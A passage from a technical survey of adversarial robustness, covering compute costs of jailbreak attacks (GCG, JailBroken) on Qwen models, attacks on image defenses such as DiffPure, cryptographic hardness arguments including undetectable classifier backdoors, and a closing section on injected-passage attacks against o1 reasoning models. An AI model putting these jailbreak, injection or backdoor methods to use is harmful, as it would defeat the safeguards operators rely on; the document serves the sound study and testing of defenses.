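GCG needs 20 times as much compute against the largest Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so most of the increase comes from each pass taking more compute rather than from additional passes. An attacker who is free to choose would use JailBroken anyway, and the compute it needs rises by a factor of only 2.8. Safety training slightly increased the compute needed for JailBroken but greatly reduced it for GCG, so a curve for one attack can be misleading about another.

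The compute to 50% success is averaged over all requests, including those on which the attack failed, so each success can take up to twice as much. Within one model, the compute needed also differed by up to five times between categories of harmful request, and an attacker who doesn't mind which kind of answer they get can pick the category that needs the least.

The paper's absolute figures seem to leave out part of the compute included in its own formula. The formula includes a judge model that checks every answer. At the stated text lengths, one check would take about 30 TFLOPs, more than the 8.2 reported for JailBroken on the smallest model. The paper also used no attacks designed for a particular defense.

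More compute doesn't always help. Strings that GCG optimised on another model succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3 8B, and the success rate levelled off early as compute increased. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* similarly found that testing more candidates per GCG step improved the attack, but with diminishing returns.

The method would be easier to use on image classifiers, because a single forward pass shows whether an attack has succeeded, without a judge, and one long run of fixed-step PGD gives the whole curve, as in the convergence test. Evaluators should draw a curve for each of several attacks and keep the lowest accuracy at every budget. The result is an upper bound on *C<sub>T</sub>*, the lowest accuracy that any attack within a budget of *T* can produce.

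The same way of counting operations works for vision transformers. ViT-B/16 has about 86 million parameters and processes an image as 197 tokens, so a gradient step takes roughly 0.1 TFLOPs and 1,000 steps take about 100 TFLOPs. That is less than GCG needed to reach 50% on the 3B language model. Convolutional networks reuse each weight at many positions, so the evaluator has to count their operations layer by layer.

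A threshold measure can still favour the wrong model. In Qian and Wegman's MNIST experiment, the adversarially trained network would rank as more robust than the Lipschitz-bounded one if judged by the compute needed to reach 50% risk, but it was less robust to longer attacks. Publishing the whole curve of risk against compute avoids this problem, as long as the curve extends far enough.

### Rewriting "robust to PGD-20"

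To turn an attack result into a compute-bounded claim, the author has to fill in several things that "robust to PGD-20" leaves out. The values in the last column are invented:

| What to state | "Robust to PGD-20" | Compute-bounded claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Iterations | All computation, converted into passes through the model |
| Amount per image | 20 iterations | 40 passes |
| Methods | PGD at one setting | Any method within the perturbation bound |
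| One-off work | Not stated | Up to 1,000 GPU-hours with the weights, but without the test images |
| Safety margin | None | The claim still holds against known attacks with 400 passes |

A claim that limits the attacker's compute might read, "No white-box attacker limited to 1,000 GPU-hours of preparation and the equivalent of 40 passes per image can reduce this model's CIFAR-10 accuracy below 45% at ε = 8/255 in the L-infinity norm."

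The unit of attack cost has to cover all computation, because an attacker could otherwise search on a slightly altered copy of the model and report no passes through the original. Work done once, before attacking individual images, needs its own limit because it can replace search on each image. For example, an attacker with the weights and 1,000 GPU-hours could train a second network that produces a perturbation for any image in one pass, then use the remaining passes to improve that perturbation.

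The safety margin allows for cheaper hardware and better attacks. A factor of ten is modest, given how much the number of queries needed for label-only attacks has fallen. With the margin, the author also can't stop at 20 steps, because 400 passes are enough for 200 steps.

A single PGD-20 result supports very little of this claim. The author would need to run several attacks with losses and step sizes tuned for 40 passes, because a larger step size alone roughly halved the accuracy of the ensemble diversity defense. The author would also need to try attacks that use the preparation time, then repeat the tests with 400 passes. Testing the bounded claim properly could therefore take far more compute than running PGD-1000, even though the claim was meant to avoid the need for such long attacks.

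The author should also explain which attacker would stop at 40 passes, since they cost only about 0.002 cents. A more realistic limit might be $1 per image, which buys a million gradient steps, or about 200 times the compute of a full AutoAttack run. At realistic prices, limiting the attacker by cost therefore means running heavier tests than most papers use.

All of this evidence would still consist of failed attacks. A certificate would prove the claim for every compute budget, which would make the limit of 40 passes unnecessary. A proof that depends on the limit would have to show that finding adversarial examples, even if they exist, takes more than the stated compute, and this would require a result about computational hardness.

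## Robustness that rests on computational hardness

Cryptographers routinely rely on computational hardness. They accept that an attacker with unlimited compute could read an encrypted message by trying every key, and claim only that no realistic attacker can. Modern cryptography usually considers attackers who run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Mądry and colleagues compared this with their own approach to adversarial examples, which considers attackers who use first-order methods, those that rely only on the loss and its gradient with respect to the image.

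### The first-order adversary

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack (one using only gradients) would find much higher maxima of the loss than PGD does. Their evidence was the restart experiment and the finding that networks trained against PGD also withstood the other attacks they tried. If the conjecture is true, testing against PGD amounts to testing against every first-order attack. They concluded that a network robust to PGD would withstand "a wide range of attacks that encompasses all current approaches". They expected it to be even more robust against attackers who can't see the gradients, because those attackers have less information.

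The prediction was roughly right for their own networks, where the best later attacks lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points beyond PGD with restarts. The expectation about attackers without gradients was less accurate, since Square Attack, which uses no gradients, beat PGD on the MNIST network.

On some other networks, the prediction failed badly. Changing only the loss defeated the Max-Mahalanobis defense and removed much of the apparent robustness of bilateral adversarial training. Both attacks were first-order, but they don't strictly refute the conjecture, which compares maxima of the same loss. This narrow version can't support a security guarantee, though, because an attacker only needs a wrong label and can use any loss that leads to one.

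### Where the analogy with cryptography fails

The comparison with cryptography is right in one respect, because Mądry and colleagues, like cryptographers, claim only that no attacker in some realistic class succeeds, rather than that no successful attack exists. Mądry and colleagues chose attackers that use first-order methods because these methods solve the vast majority of optimisation problems in machine learning, and because researchers don't yet understand the computational complexity of many such problems.

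However, restricting an attacker to a class of methods doesn't limit its running time. A first-order attacker can take a trillion steps, and a polynomial-time attacker can use a method that nobody has published yet. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) considers attackers who search for a nearby misclassified input by querying whether particular inputs are misclassified. It shows that these attackers can need exponentially many queries if they query only inputs within the permitted distance, but can succeed in polynomial time if they also query inputs farther away. PGD also evaluates only permitted inputs, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because it uses gradients. The theorem does show that a natural restriction on methods can exclude every efficient attack.

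Cryptographers also have a better reason to believe that attacks will fail. They often prove that anyone who breaks a scheme could also solve a well-studied problem, such as factoring large numbers, that many people have tried and failed to solve efficiently. No such proof exists for adversarially trained networks. The evidence that they are hard to attack comes from failed attacks on these networks or similar ones.

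Cryptographic schemes also have a security parameter, such as the length of the key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try but adds little work for the legitimate user. "Polynomial time" is meaningful only when a size like this can grow, and a CIFAR-10 classifier has a fixed size. If an attacker can change each of the 3,072 colour values by at most 8 levels, each value has at most 17 possible settings, so the attacker could in principle try all of the roughly 10<sup>3780</sup> permitted images. That number is enormous but constant. A defender could instead claim that an attack takes at least 2<sup>80</sup> operations, but would need some basis for this figure, and adversarial training doesn't provide one.

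### A classifier with an error that nobody can find

A thought experiment shows what a defender could claim with a real hardness assumption. It uses a one-way function *g*, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given *g*(*s*) for a random string *s*, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding *s* or any other string with the same output.

Suppose *h* is a CIFAR-10 classifier with certificates for half the test images at ε = 8/255, and known attacks break the other half. Its worst-case accuracy is therefore 50%. A designer draws a random 256-bit string *s*, computes *v* = *g*(*s*) and deletes *s*. The designer then builds a new classifier that reads the lowest bit of each of the first 256 colour values in an image. The new classifier returns *h*'s label unless *g* maps these bits to *v*, in which case it returns a different label.

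Writing *s* into the lowest bits changes each colour value by at most one level, so every image with a certificate for *h* has an adversarial example for the new classifier well within the bound. Known attacks still succeed on the other half of the images, so worst-case accuracy is 0%.

An attacker with white-box access can read *g* and *v* in the code, but to fool the classifier on the certified images, they still have to find a string that *g* maps to *v*. If *g* is one-way, no feasible attack reduces accuracy noticeably below 50%. A claim of 50% accuracy is therefore plausibly true against attackers with bounded compute, even if the bound is very large, although it is false in the worst case.

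As with hash functions, some short program contains the answer, so the compute-bounded claim has to be limited to attackers chosen before the designer draws *s*. In practice, this means assuming that nobody kept a copy of *s*. Anyone who did could fool the classifier on every image, which makes *s* the key to a backdoor. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) describes a related result by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, who showed how someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in a classifier and then control its output with tiny changes to the input.

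Which accuracy matters depends on why someone is asking. For an owner who wants protection from attackers and is sure that *s* is gone, the 50% figure is the useful one, and it would be a mistake to reject the classifier for its 0% worst-case accuracy. An engineer who worries about accidents can also ignore the hidden error, since the probability that an ordinary photograph contains *s* in those bits is around 2<sup>−256</sup>. But a researcher who wants a classifier to rely on what people see in an image should care about the 0%, because this classifier changes its label in response to changes in the lowest bits, which people don't notice.

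The example does not support a claim based on PGD-20. No number of restarts or change of loss would reveal the hidden error, and the designer can explain why.

### A construction with digital signatures

Garg and colleagues proved that such a gap between bounded and unbounded attackers can exist in a learning problem. They define robustness through a game in which a challenger trains a classifier, draws a test input and gives it to an attacker. The attacker wins by returning a permitted alteration of the input that the classifier mislabels. If the challenger runs efficiently, anyone who can break the classifier can refute a compute-bounded claim in this form by winning more often than the claim allows.

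Their main construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the private key, no efficient attacker can produce a valid signature for a new message.

The construction can start from any vulnerable classifier *h*. Suppose it mislabels 5% of unaltered images, and an attacker who changes 100 bits of an image can fool it 90% of the time. These numbers and those below are invented. Garg and colleagues then change the learning problem as follows:

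1. For each image, generate a fresh private key and public key.
2. Sign the image with the private key, which gives a signature of 512 bits.
3. Encode the public key with an error-correcting code that uses 20,000 bits, so that a reader can recover the key even if someone changes 2,000 of them.
4. Combine the image, the signature and the encoded public key into one input, and discard the private key.

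The new classifier recovers the public key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it returns *h*'s label for the image. If not, it rejects the input. Suppose the attacker may change up to 2,000 bits of the whole input:

| What the attacker changes | Bits changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 100 | The signature no longer matches, so the classifier rejects the input |
| Signature | Up to 512 | The classifier rejects the input or gives the image its original label |
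| Image, signature and public key, using the attacker's own keys | More than 2,000 | The change exceeds the limit |
| Image and signature, keeping the public key | Up to 612 | The attack works, but only if the attacker can forge a signature |

The error rate stays at about 5% against an efficient attacker, who can't forge the signature. An attacker with unlimited compute can try signatures until one is valid, and fools the classifier on 90% of inputs by changing at most 612 bits in each. The general theorem extends this result to any starting classifier, assuming that sufficiently hard one-way functions exist.

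This is a real proof of compute-bounded robustness, but the method has a weakness as a model for image classification. The signature protects *h* from altered images without making it any better at recognising them. If ordinary noise or compression changes a single bit of the image, the classifier almost certainly rejects it, and in the game that rejection counts as a success for the defender.

The classifier by Garg and colleagues mentioned earlier always returns a label, and only an attacker with unlimited compute can fool it about half the time. Inputs with label 1 carry many copies of a valid signature, and inputs with label 0 carry many copies of an invalid one. The classifier returns 1 if it finds any valid copy. To turn a 1 into a 0, an attacker has to spoil every copy, which takes too many changes. To turn a 0 into a 1, the attacker needs only one valid copy, but has to forge it.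 An attacker with unlimited compute can do this for every input with label 0, which is half of them. This is similar to the one-way function example, except that the hard problem is part of the learning task rather than something the designer hid in the classifier.

Both constructions depend on unproven assumptions, and another theorem by Garg and colleagues explains why this is hard to avoid. It concerns NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. For a given classifier and test input, one can write a logical formula whose solutions are the permitted changes that cause an error. If unlimited attackers succeed noticeably more often than efficient ones, many of these formulas have solutions that no efficient algorithm finds. The theorem shows how to turn such formulas into random puzzles that almost always have a solution, but that efficient algorithms almost never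 solve.

The existence of such puzzles would imply that P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. Any proof that efficient attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones therefore has to rely on an unproven assumption, at least when the learner and the source of the data are efficient. Certificates need no such assumption because they hold against all attackers, regardless of compute. Garg and colleagues leave open whether natural problems such as image classification allow a gap between efficient and unlimited attackers.

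### Settings in which efficient attacks succeed

For some kinds of data, limiting the attacker to polynomial time hardly helps the defender. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, studied inputs with *n* coordinates drawn independently of each other, such as strings of random bits. They measured a change by the number of coordinates it affects, which is called the Hamming distance. Suppose a classifier makes errors on a share μ of unaltered inputs. They proved that a polynomial-time attacker can raise the error rate to any chosen ρ below 1 while changing, on average, at most

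$$b=\frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{n\,\ln\frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

coordinates. The attacker doesn't need to see inside the classifier, only to query it, to learn the true labels of chosen inputs and to draw new samples.

The attack goes through the coordinates in order. At each one, it repeatedly fills in the remaining coordinates at random to estimate the probability that the finished input will be misclassified. If some value for the current coordinate would raise this probability by at least a small amount τ, the attack uses that value. If the original value would lower the probability by at least τ, the attack replaces it with one that doesn't. Otherwise it keeps the original value.

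Each replacement adds at least about τ to the probability of misclassification on average. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the attacker makes at most about 1/τ replacements, where τ is on the order of 1/√*n*. Once every coordinate is fixed, the probability is 0 or 1, because the input is either misclassified or not. The attack prevents large drops, and with a suitable τ, small drops rarely add up to a fall from μ to 0, so the probability nearly always ends at 1.

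For an initial error rate of 10% and a target of 99%, the formula allows about 46,000 changes (4.6%) to an input with a million coordinates. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, it allows about 2,550 (83%). The result is therefore powerful for very large inputs but has little bearing on images of this size, even apart from the other differences.

Etesami and colleagues strengthened the theorem by making the required number of changes depend much less on the initial error rate. If a classifier errs on one input in *n*, the earlier bound exceeds the number of coordinates and is therefore useless. The newer attack still needs only √*n* changes, up to a logarithmic factor, and runs in polynomial time. This number of changes matches, up to a constant factor, the best guarantee for an attacker with unlimited compute on such data.

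These theorems don't contradict the signature construction, because a signature depends on the image it signs, so the coordinates are not independent. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph also depend on each other. The distance measures also differ, since Hamming distance lets the attacker change a coordinate by any amount, while an L-infinity bound lets them change every coordinate slightly. Image classifiers fall outside both results, so we don't know from theory whether a compute limit could protect them.

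### Limits on the learner

Other theorems also connect adversarial examples with computational hardness, but in these the defender faces the hard problem. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable. A robust classifier may not exist, finding one may take too much data, finding one may take too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet.

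They constructed a task to show that the third reason is possible. In this task, an ordinary accurate classifier is easy to learn, a robust one exists, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify it. But learning the robust classifier takes exponentially many steps for any algorithm in the statistical query model, where algorithms learn from averages over the data instead of from individual examples. Most known learning algorithms fit this model, including the gradient descent used to train neural networks. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) later constructed a similar task whose difficulty rests on a standard cryptographic assumption.

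This kind of hardness doesn't protect against attacks, because the learner ends up with a vulnerable classifier and the theorem doesn't show that its adversarial examples are hard to find. These results help explain why robust training is difficult, but they don't support a compute-bounded claim.

The two kinds of hardness can occur together. Garg and colleagues applied their signature construction to a task on which every efficient learner produces a vulnerable classifier. On the resulting task, efficient learners still can't produce a classifier that is robust against attackers with unlimited compute, but there is a classifier that withstands efficient attackers.

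*Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, a more recent paper, studies when the learner's problem is tractable. It notes that an efficient algorithm can learn a classifier about as accurate as the best robust one, but that this classifier may not be robust itself. It leaves open whether some classes of robust functions can be learned efficiently only through non-robust classifiers.

### Worst-case and typical hardness

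Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-hard. This is a worst-case result, meaning that no efficient algorithm works for every ReLU network unless P = NP. Finding adversarial examples could still be easy on almost every network that people train.

The proof uses networks built to encode logical puzzles. If *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1, then

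$$1-\max(0,\;1-a-b-c)$$

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 when all three are 0. A single ReLU can therefore check whether a condition such as "*a* or *b* or *c*" holds. By combining many of these checks, someone can build a network that gives a particular output only if its input satisfies every condition in a puzzle. Finding such an input means solving the puzzle, and an algorithm that could do this for every network could solve every puzzle.

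Training on photographs isn't designed to build computationally hard problems into a network, and experience suggests that it rarely does so by accident. Even on the robust models that Doldo and colleagues tested, successful PGD runs usually took only a few steps. Cryptography needs problems that are hard for randomly drawn keys, because a scheme would be useless if only a few unusual keys were secure. A defender likewise needs attacks to be hard on typical test images.

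PGD can miss many adversarial examples that are not hard to find in the cryptographic sense. On the MNIST network for which PGD's estimate was almost ten points too high, Tjeng and colleagues' exact solver took only seconds per image.

Verification often takes much longer than a successful attack because an attacker needs only one adversarial example, while a verifier has to rule out every one. A verifier may run out of time on a large network because the proof is hard to find, even if an attack would be easy to find.

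### Attackers and defenders with different budgets

Recent theory compares the attacker's compute with the defender's instead of limiting only the attacker's. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, consider attackers who may submit any input, not just a slightly altered one. The defender may flag suspicious inputs, and an attack succeeds only if its inputs are flagged about as often as natural ones.

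They prove that every efficiently learnable classification task has either a defense or a transferable attack. The defense is a single model that withstands every attacker with less than about the square root of the defender's compute, and the transferable attack fools every defender with less than about the square root of the attacker's compute.

The proof treats the contest as a game in which both sides can choose at random among small programs. If the defender has the better strategy, it yields a defense, and if the attacker does, it yields an attack that works on all small defenders. The theorem doesn't establish which exists for image classification.

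The square-root limit is also severe in practice. If we ignore constant factors and count a circuit gate as one arithmetic operation, a defender who uses 10<sup>20</sup> operations is protected only against attackers who use up to about 10<sup>10</sup>. That is roughly a tenth of the computation in one gradient step on ViT-B/16, so the guarantee would not cover even PGD-1.

Gluch and colleagues also show that hardness can help the attacker. In one of their tasks, each input contains a public key, a bit and an encrypted copy of that bit, and the correct label is the bit that was encrypted. On natural inputs, a classifier can read the label from the unencrypted bit. The attacker replaces the unencrypted bit with a random one, so it is wrong half the time. This changes at most one bit of the input, and a defender who can't break the encryption can't detect the change or recover the right label.

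Another of their theorems compares a fixed, published model with a defender who can do more computation after seeing the input. They construct a task in which every correct answer continues a long calculation that nobody can shorten. An attacker can feed a published model's answers back to it as new questions until it gets one wrong, and use encryption to hide how far the calculation has gone. A defender who continues the calculation from the question they receive can still answer correctly. Under several cryptographic assumptions, this defender withstands attackers that defeat every published model with the same training compute. The task allows many valid answers to each question, so the result doesn't apply directly to classifiers, but it proves that computation at test time can sometimes provide robustness that training alone can't.

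## Defenses that make each attack step expensive

Some image defenses do a lot of computation on every input. They randomly transform the image, clean it with a second neural network, or run an optimisation before returning a label. An attacker who wants gradients through the whole defense has to repeat that computation at every PGD step, so an attack that takes seconds on a plain classifier can take hours. The extra computation may protect the model, but it also makes the model hard to test, and it is easy to mistake that difficulty for protection.

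### Averaging over random choices

Suppose a defense shifts and resizes each image at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random draw tells the attacker how to raise the loss for that draw, but the next draw may need a different change. The attacker therefore looks for a perturbation that raises the average loss over all draws. With ω for the defense's random choices, each PGD step uses the average gradient over *k* fresh draws:

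$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x^{t},\,y;\,\omega_i).$$

Researchers call this expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye and colleagues used it to break the random resizing defense described earlier.

EOT averages the gradient over *k* random samples, which multiplies the compute for each step by *k*. The random error in the average shrinks only with the square root of *k*, so 20 samples reduce it by a factor of about 4.5, and reducing it by another factor of 10 would take 2,000 samples. Each PGD step draws new samples, so some of the remaining error cancels out over a long run.

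A defense may choose at random among an enormous number of settings, but Carlini and colleagues warn that exponentially many settings may not make attacks exponentially harder. Attackers can often build an image that fools the classifier under a moderate number of settings and find that it also works under new ones. If the image works under 20 out of 20 freshly drawn settings, the attacker can be 95% confident that it works under at least 86% of all settings, whether there are a thousand of them or 2<sup>100</sup>.

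Carlini and colleagues also suggest fixing the random choices and attacking the resulting deterministic classifier. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty. Once it works, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and check that the success rate starts to fall.

### Purification by a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise from images in many small steps. Starting from pure noise, it can generate new pictures. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used such models for a defense called DiffPure, which first mixes the input *x<sub>a</sub>* with random noise *z*:

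$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,z.$$

The value of α falls from 1 toward 0 as noise is added. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of adversarial and clean images closer together, so enough noise should hide the perturbation, but too much also hides the object in the picture. For their main CIFAR-10 test at ε = 8/255, they ran the first tenth of the noising process and reversed it in 100 denoising steps, each a thousandth of the full process.

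An attacker who computes gradients through all of this needs the following number of network passes per image:

$$\text{PGD steps}\times\text{restarts}\times\text{random samples}\times\text{denoising steps}.$$

An attack with 200 PGD steps, one start, 20 random samples per step and 100 denoising steps per sample needs 200 × 1 × 20 × 100 = 400,000 forward passes per image, compared with 200 for a plain classifier. Testing all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 4 billion forward passes. Each forward pass also has a matching backward pass.

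Memory is a separate obstacle. Ordinary backpropagation stores intermediate results from every denoising step, which may not fit on a GPU. Evaluators have several ways around this:

- Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is the substitution that Athalye and colleagues used against thermometer encoding. With a purifier, the attacker often pretends on the backward pass that it returned its input unchanged.
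- The adjoint method recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. It needs little memory, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate.
- A surrogate process removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and the attacker backpropagates through those.
- Gradient checkpointing stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the others when needed. It gives the exact gradient in exchange for extra compute.

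### The evaluator's budget as a hidden limit

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with the adjoint method and 20 random samples per step. They used only 512 test images, citing the large amount of compute required. *NADD* (2026), which proposes a newer purification defense, also uses 20 samples and 512 images for the same reason.

Testing on 512 images gives a sampling error of about ±4 points at 95% confidence when accuracy is near 50%, and this error can make the measured accuracy too high or too low. An attack that uses too few random samples or inaccurate gradients is weaker on every image, which raises the measured accuracy.

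Nie and colleagues presented their result as robustness to strong adaptive attacks and set no compute limit for the attacker. Readers who take it as a claim about white-box attackers in general are implicitly assuming that those attackers have no more GPU memory or working time than the evaluator had.

The attack on a diffusion purifier in *Keep It Real* (2025) processed 16 images a day on each A100, a data-centre GPU. At that rate, a full test on 10,000 images would take one GPU 625 days. A single image takes an hour and a half and costs about $3 at the rental price assumed earlier. The full test is too expensive for many research groups, but an attacker with one valuable target can easily afford the attack.

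### What happened to DiffPure's accuracy

Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 under AutoAttack with EOT, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture without extra training data. The original test required a lot of compute. At AutoAttack's usual 100 iterations, one Auto-PGD run with 20 EOT samples and 100 denoising steps takes 200,000 forward passes per image.

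Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, attacked DiffPure with PGD and EOT, once with adjoint gradients and once with a surrogate. They also tested GDMP, which guides the denoising so that the result stays close to the input, and DISCO, a purifier that doesn't use diffusion. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, later used checkpointing to compute exact gradients for DiffPure. The table shows what changed in each comparison:

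| Defense | Change to the attack | Robust accuracy | Cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, Lee and Kim | Adjoint gradient to surrogate | 74.38% to 46.84% | Better gradient |
| DiffPure, Lee and Kim | AutoAttack to PGD with EOT | 63.60% to 46.84% | Different attack |
| GDMP, Lee and Kim | BPDA to surrogate | 75.59% to 24.06% | Better gradient |
| DISCO, Lee and Kim | BPDA to direct gradient | 47.18% to 0.00% | Better gradient |
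| DiffPure, Li and colleagues | Lee and Kim's attack to exact gradient | 51.13% to 45.83% | Better gradient, which took more compute |
| DiffPure, Li and colleagues | 20 to 40 random samples | 45.83% to 45.64% | More compute, almost no effect |
| DiffPure, Li and colleagues | 200 to 400 PGD steps | 45.83% to 46.16% | More compute, almost no effect |

The two series for DiffPure aren't directly comparable, because Li and colleagues start from an original figure of 71.29%. But both contain a large drop that had little to do with the amount of compute. Lee and Kim's most effective gradient came from a surrogate, which runs fewer denoising steps than the full defense and so takes fewer network passes. A defender therefore can't justify the 70.64% figure by limiting the claim to the compute used in the original evaluation.

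Extra compute did help in the step from 51.13% to 45.83%, because computing the exact gradient required going through every denoising step. The drop is only a little larger than the sampling error for 512 images, so it is less certain than the others. Li and colleagues then doubled the samples and the steps separately, and neither change made the attack stronger. This standard convergence test suggests that 20 samples were enough for this defense once the gradients were exact.

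When Nie and colleagues replaced DiffPure's random denoising with a deterministic version, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They suggested that randomness made the defense stronger. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison with exact gradients and got 45.83% for random denoising and 41.21% for a deterministic sampler, a gap of less than five points instead of about 31. Most of the original gap probably came from the difficulty of attacking through the randomness with inaccurate gradients, rather than from real robustness.

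*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed exact gradients with EOT and also found DiffPure and GDMP less robust than their original papers claimed. *Keep It Real* first attacked a purifier with gradients from a separate U-Net, which worked no better than random noise. Those gradients carried no usable signal, so running the attack longer wouldn't have helped. A second attack with 100 PGD iterations reduced the estimated worst-case accuracy to 14.1%. That figure may be somewhat too low, because the purifier's randomness sometimes causes errors on images the model otherwise classifies correctly (see the discussion of chance successes under restarts).

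*TARO* (2026) reports the lowest published robust accuracy for a version of DiffPure, 0.0% under DiffBreak, an attack that Kassis and colleagues introduced in 2025. DiffBreak makes smooth, large-scale changes that a denoiser has trouble removing, and it limits them by perceptual similarity instead of an L-infinity or L2 bound. The result shows a practical weakness, but it doesn't count against the original claim because the threat model is different. The test covered only 64 images, again because EOT takes so much compute.

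Limited memory is becoming a weaker reason to use approximate gradients. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes a method that computes exact gradients through the whole purification process, using memory that doesn't grow with the number of steps. The attacker still has to run all the passes.

### Optimisation at test time

A defense can also solve an optimisation problem or an equation for every input, for example by adjusting the image until it is typical under a generative model. If the defense takes *m* inner steps, an attack of *n* PGD steps needs about *n* × *m* passes. The inner loop also makes gradients unreliable, much as a long denoising process does.

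Lee and Kim advise evaluators to use PGD with EOT and to backpropagate through the full defense, or through a surrogate if memory runs out. They say their advice generally follows the recommendations of *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), in which Croce, Gowal and colleagues examined such defenses. They also cite that paper for the importance of finding worst-case perturbations.

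Lee and Kim's test of SODEF, which solves a differential equation on top of an existing classifier, shows that a defense can add computation for every image and still make the model less robust. Under AutoAttack, the classifier alone had 53.69% robust accuracy. Adding SODEF seemed to raise this to 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients, but with the full gradient, accuracy fell to 49.28%, more than four points below the classifier alone.

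### Attack cost compared with defense cost

The defender pays to run the defense once on every image that arrives, while the attacker runs it many times on each image they attack. To find out who gains from an expensive defense, we can divide the cost of an attack by the cost of running the defense once. The table counts forward passes for a 200-step attack, and the purifier rows count only passes through the diffusion model:

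| Defense | Run once | Attack one image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 100 denoising steps, no randomness | 100 | 20,000 | 200 |
| 100 denoising steps, attacker averages 20 samples | 100 | 400,000 | 4,000 |
| One denoising step, attacker averages 20 samples | 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The 100 denoising steps multiply the compute needed to run the defense and to attack it by 100, so they give the defender no relative advantage. Only the randomness raises the ratio of attack compute to defense compute, because the attacker needs 20 samples where the defender draws one.

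An attacker can cancel that factor by using a gradient that takes less compute. A surrogate with five denoising steps would take 200 × 20 × 5 = 20,000 passes, which brings the ratio for the 100-step purifier back down to 200. In Li and colleagues' comparison, Lee and Kim's attack left accuracy only about five points higher than exact gradients did.

The denoising steps also add little robustness. With the deterministic sampler, Li and colleagues measured 41.21% robust accuracy for 100 denoising steps and 41.41% for one. The random sampler reached 45.83% with 100 steps, about four percentage points more than the one-step version, but it used 100 times as much compute per image. Nie and colleagues themselves list slow purification as a major limitation that rules out real-time use.

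Some randomized defenses add very little computation. The voting defense by Addepalli and colleagues adds its noise late in the network, so only the last layers have to run for each of the 100 samples. On one GPU, this increased computation by just 2%. An attacker can average the 100 gradients where the noise enters and then go back through the rest of the network once, so the attack also needs far less than 100 times the computation.

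Higher absolute costs can still deter some attackers when the ratio stays the same. Suppose every forward pass costs a ten-thousandth of a cent, roughly the earlier price of a gradient step. Attacking the plain classifier then costs 0.02 cents per image, and attacking the 100-step purifier with 20 samples costs 40 cents. The purifier would discourage attackers who expect to earn between 0.02 and 40 cents per image. However, the defender pays $100 instead of $1 for every million images, including the harmless ones. This could be worthwhile for a filter that faces many low-value attacks, provided the attackers have no cheaper method. The defender would still have to meet the requirements for any compute-bounded claim, such as saying who the attacker is and allowing a margin for better attacks.

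Increasing the compute an attack needs provides much stronger security when the attacker's compute grows faster than the defender's, as it does when a cryptographic key gets longer. An extra denoising step does not have this effect, and extra randomness helps only as long as attackers need more samples to average it out.

With adversarial training, by contrast, the defender does most of the computation once, during training. A 2024 project called AdvXL trained a network with about a billion parameters on about five billion examples and reached 71% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. The training took a huge amount of compute, but classifying a new image takes only a single forward pass.

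### Reasoning models that think for longer

The idea of using more computation at test time to gain robustness has returned with language models. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and operators can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. They didn't train the models against the attacks.

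Their plots show the attack's success rate by colour, with the defender's compute on one axis and the attacker's resources on the other. Many of the tasks were simple sums or other mathematical problems. The prompt told the model to ignore a marked passage, where the attacker could write anything to make the model give a chosen answer, such as 42. One attack filled the passage with examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted. In another, a language model proposed a new text after each failure, for up to 25 attempts. Attackers succeeded more often with more resources, but for a fixed amount of resources, their success rate usually fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer.

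This is more informative than a success rate at a single budget, but it doesn't give the ratio of the attacker's compute to the defender's. Zaremba and colleagues measured the attacker's resources in prompt tokens, queries or optimisation steps, depending on the attack, and the defender's in reasoning compute. These units also hide how the two are connected. The model reasons again for every query, so 25 queries take roughly ten times the compute if it reasons ten times as long. Attackers who run their own copy have to supply that extra compute, and those charged by usage have to pay for it.

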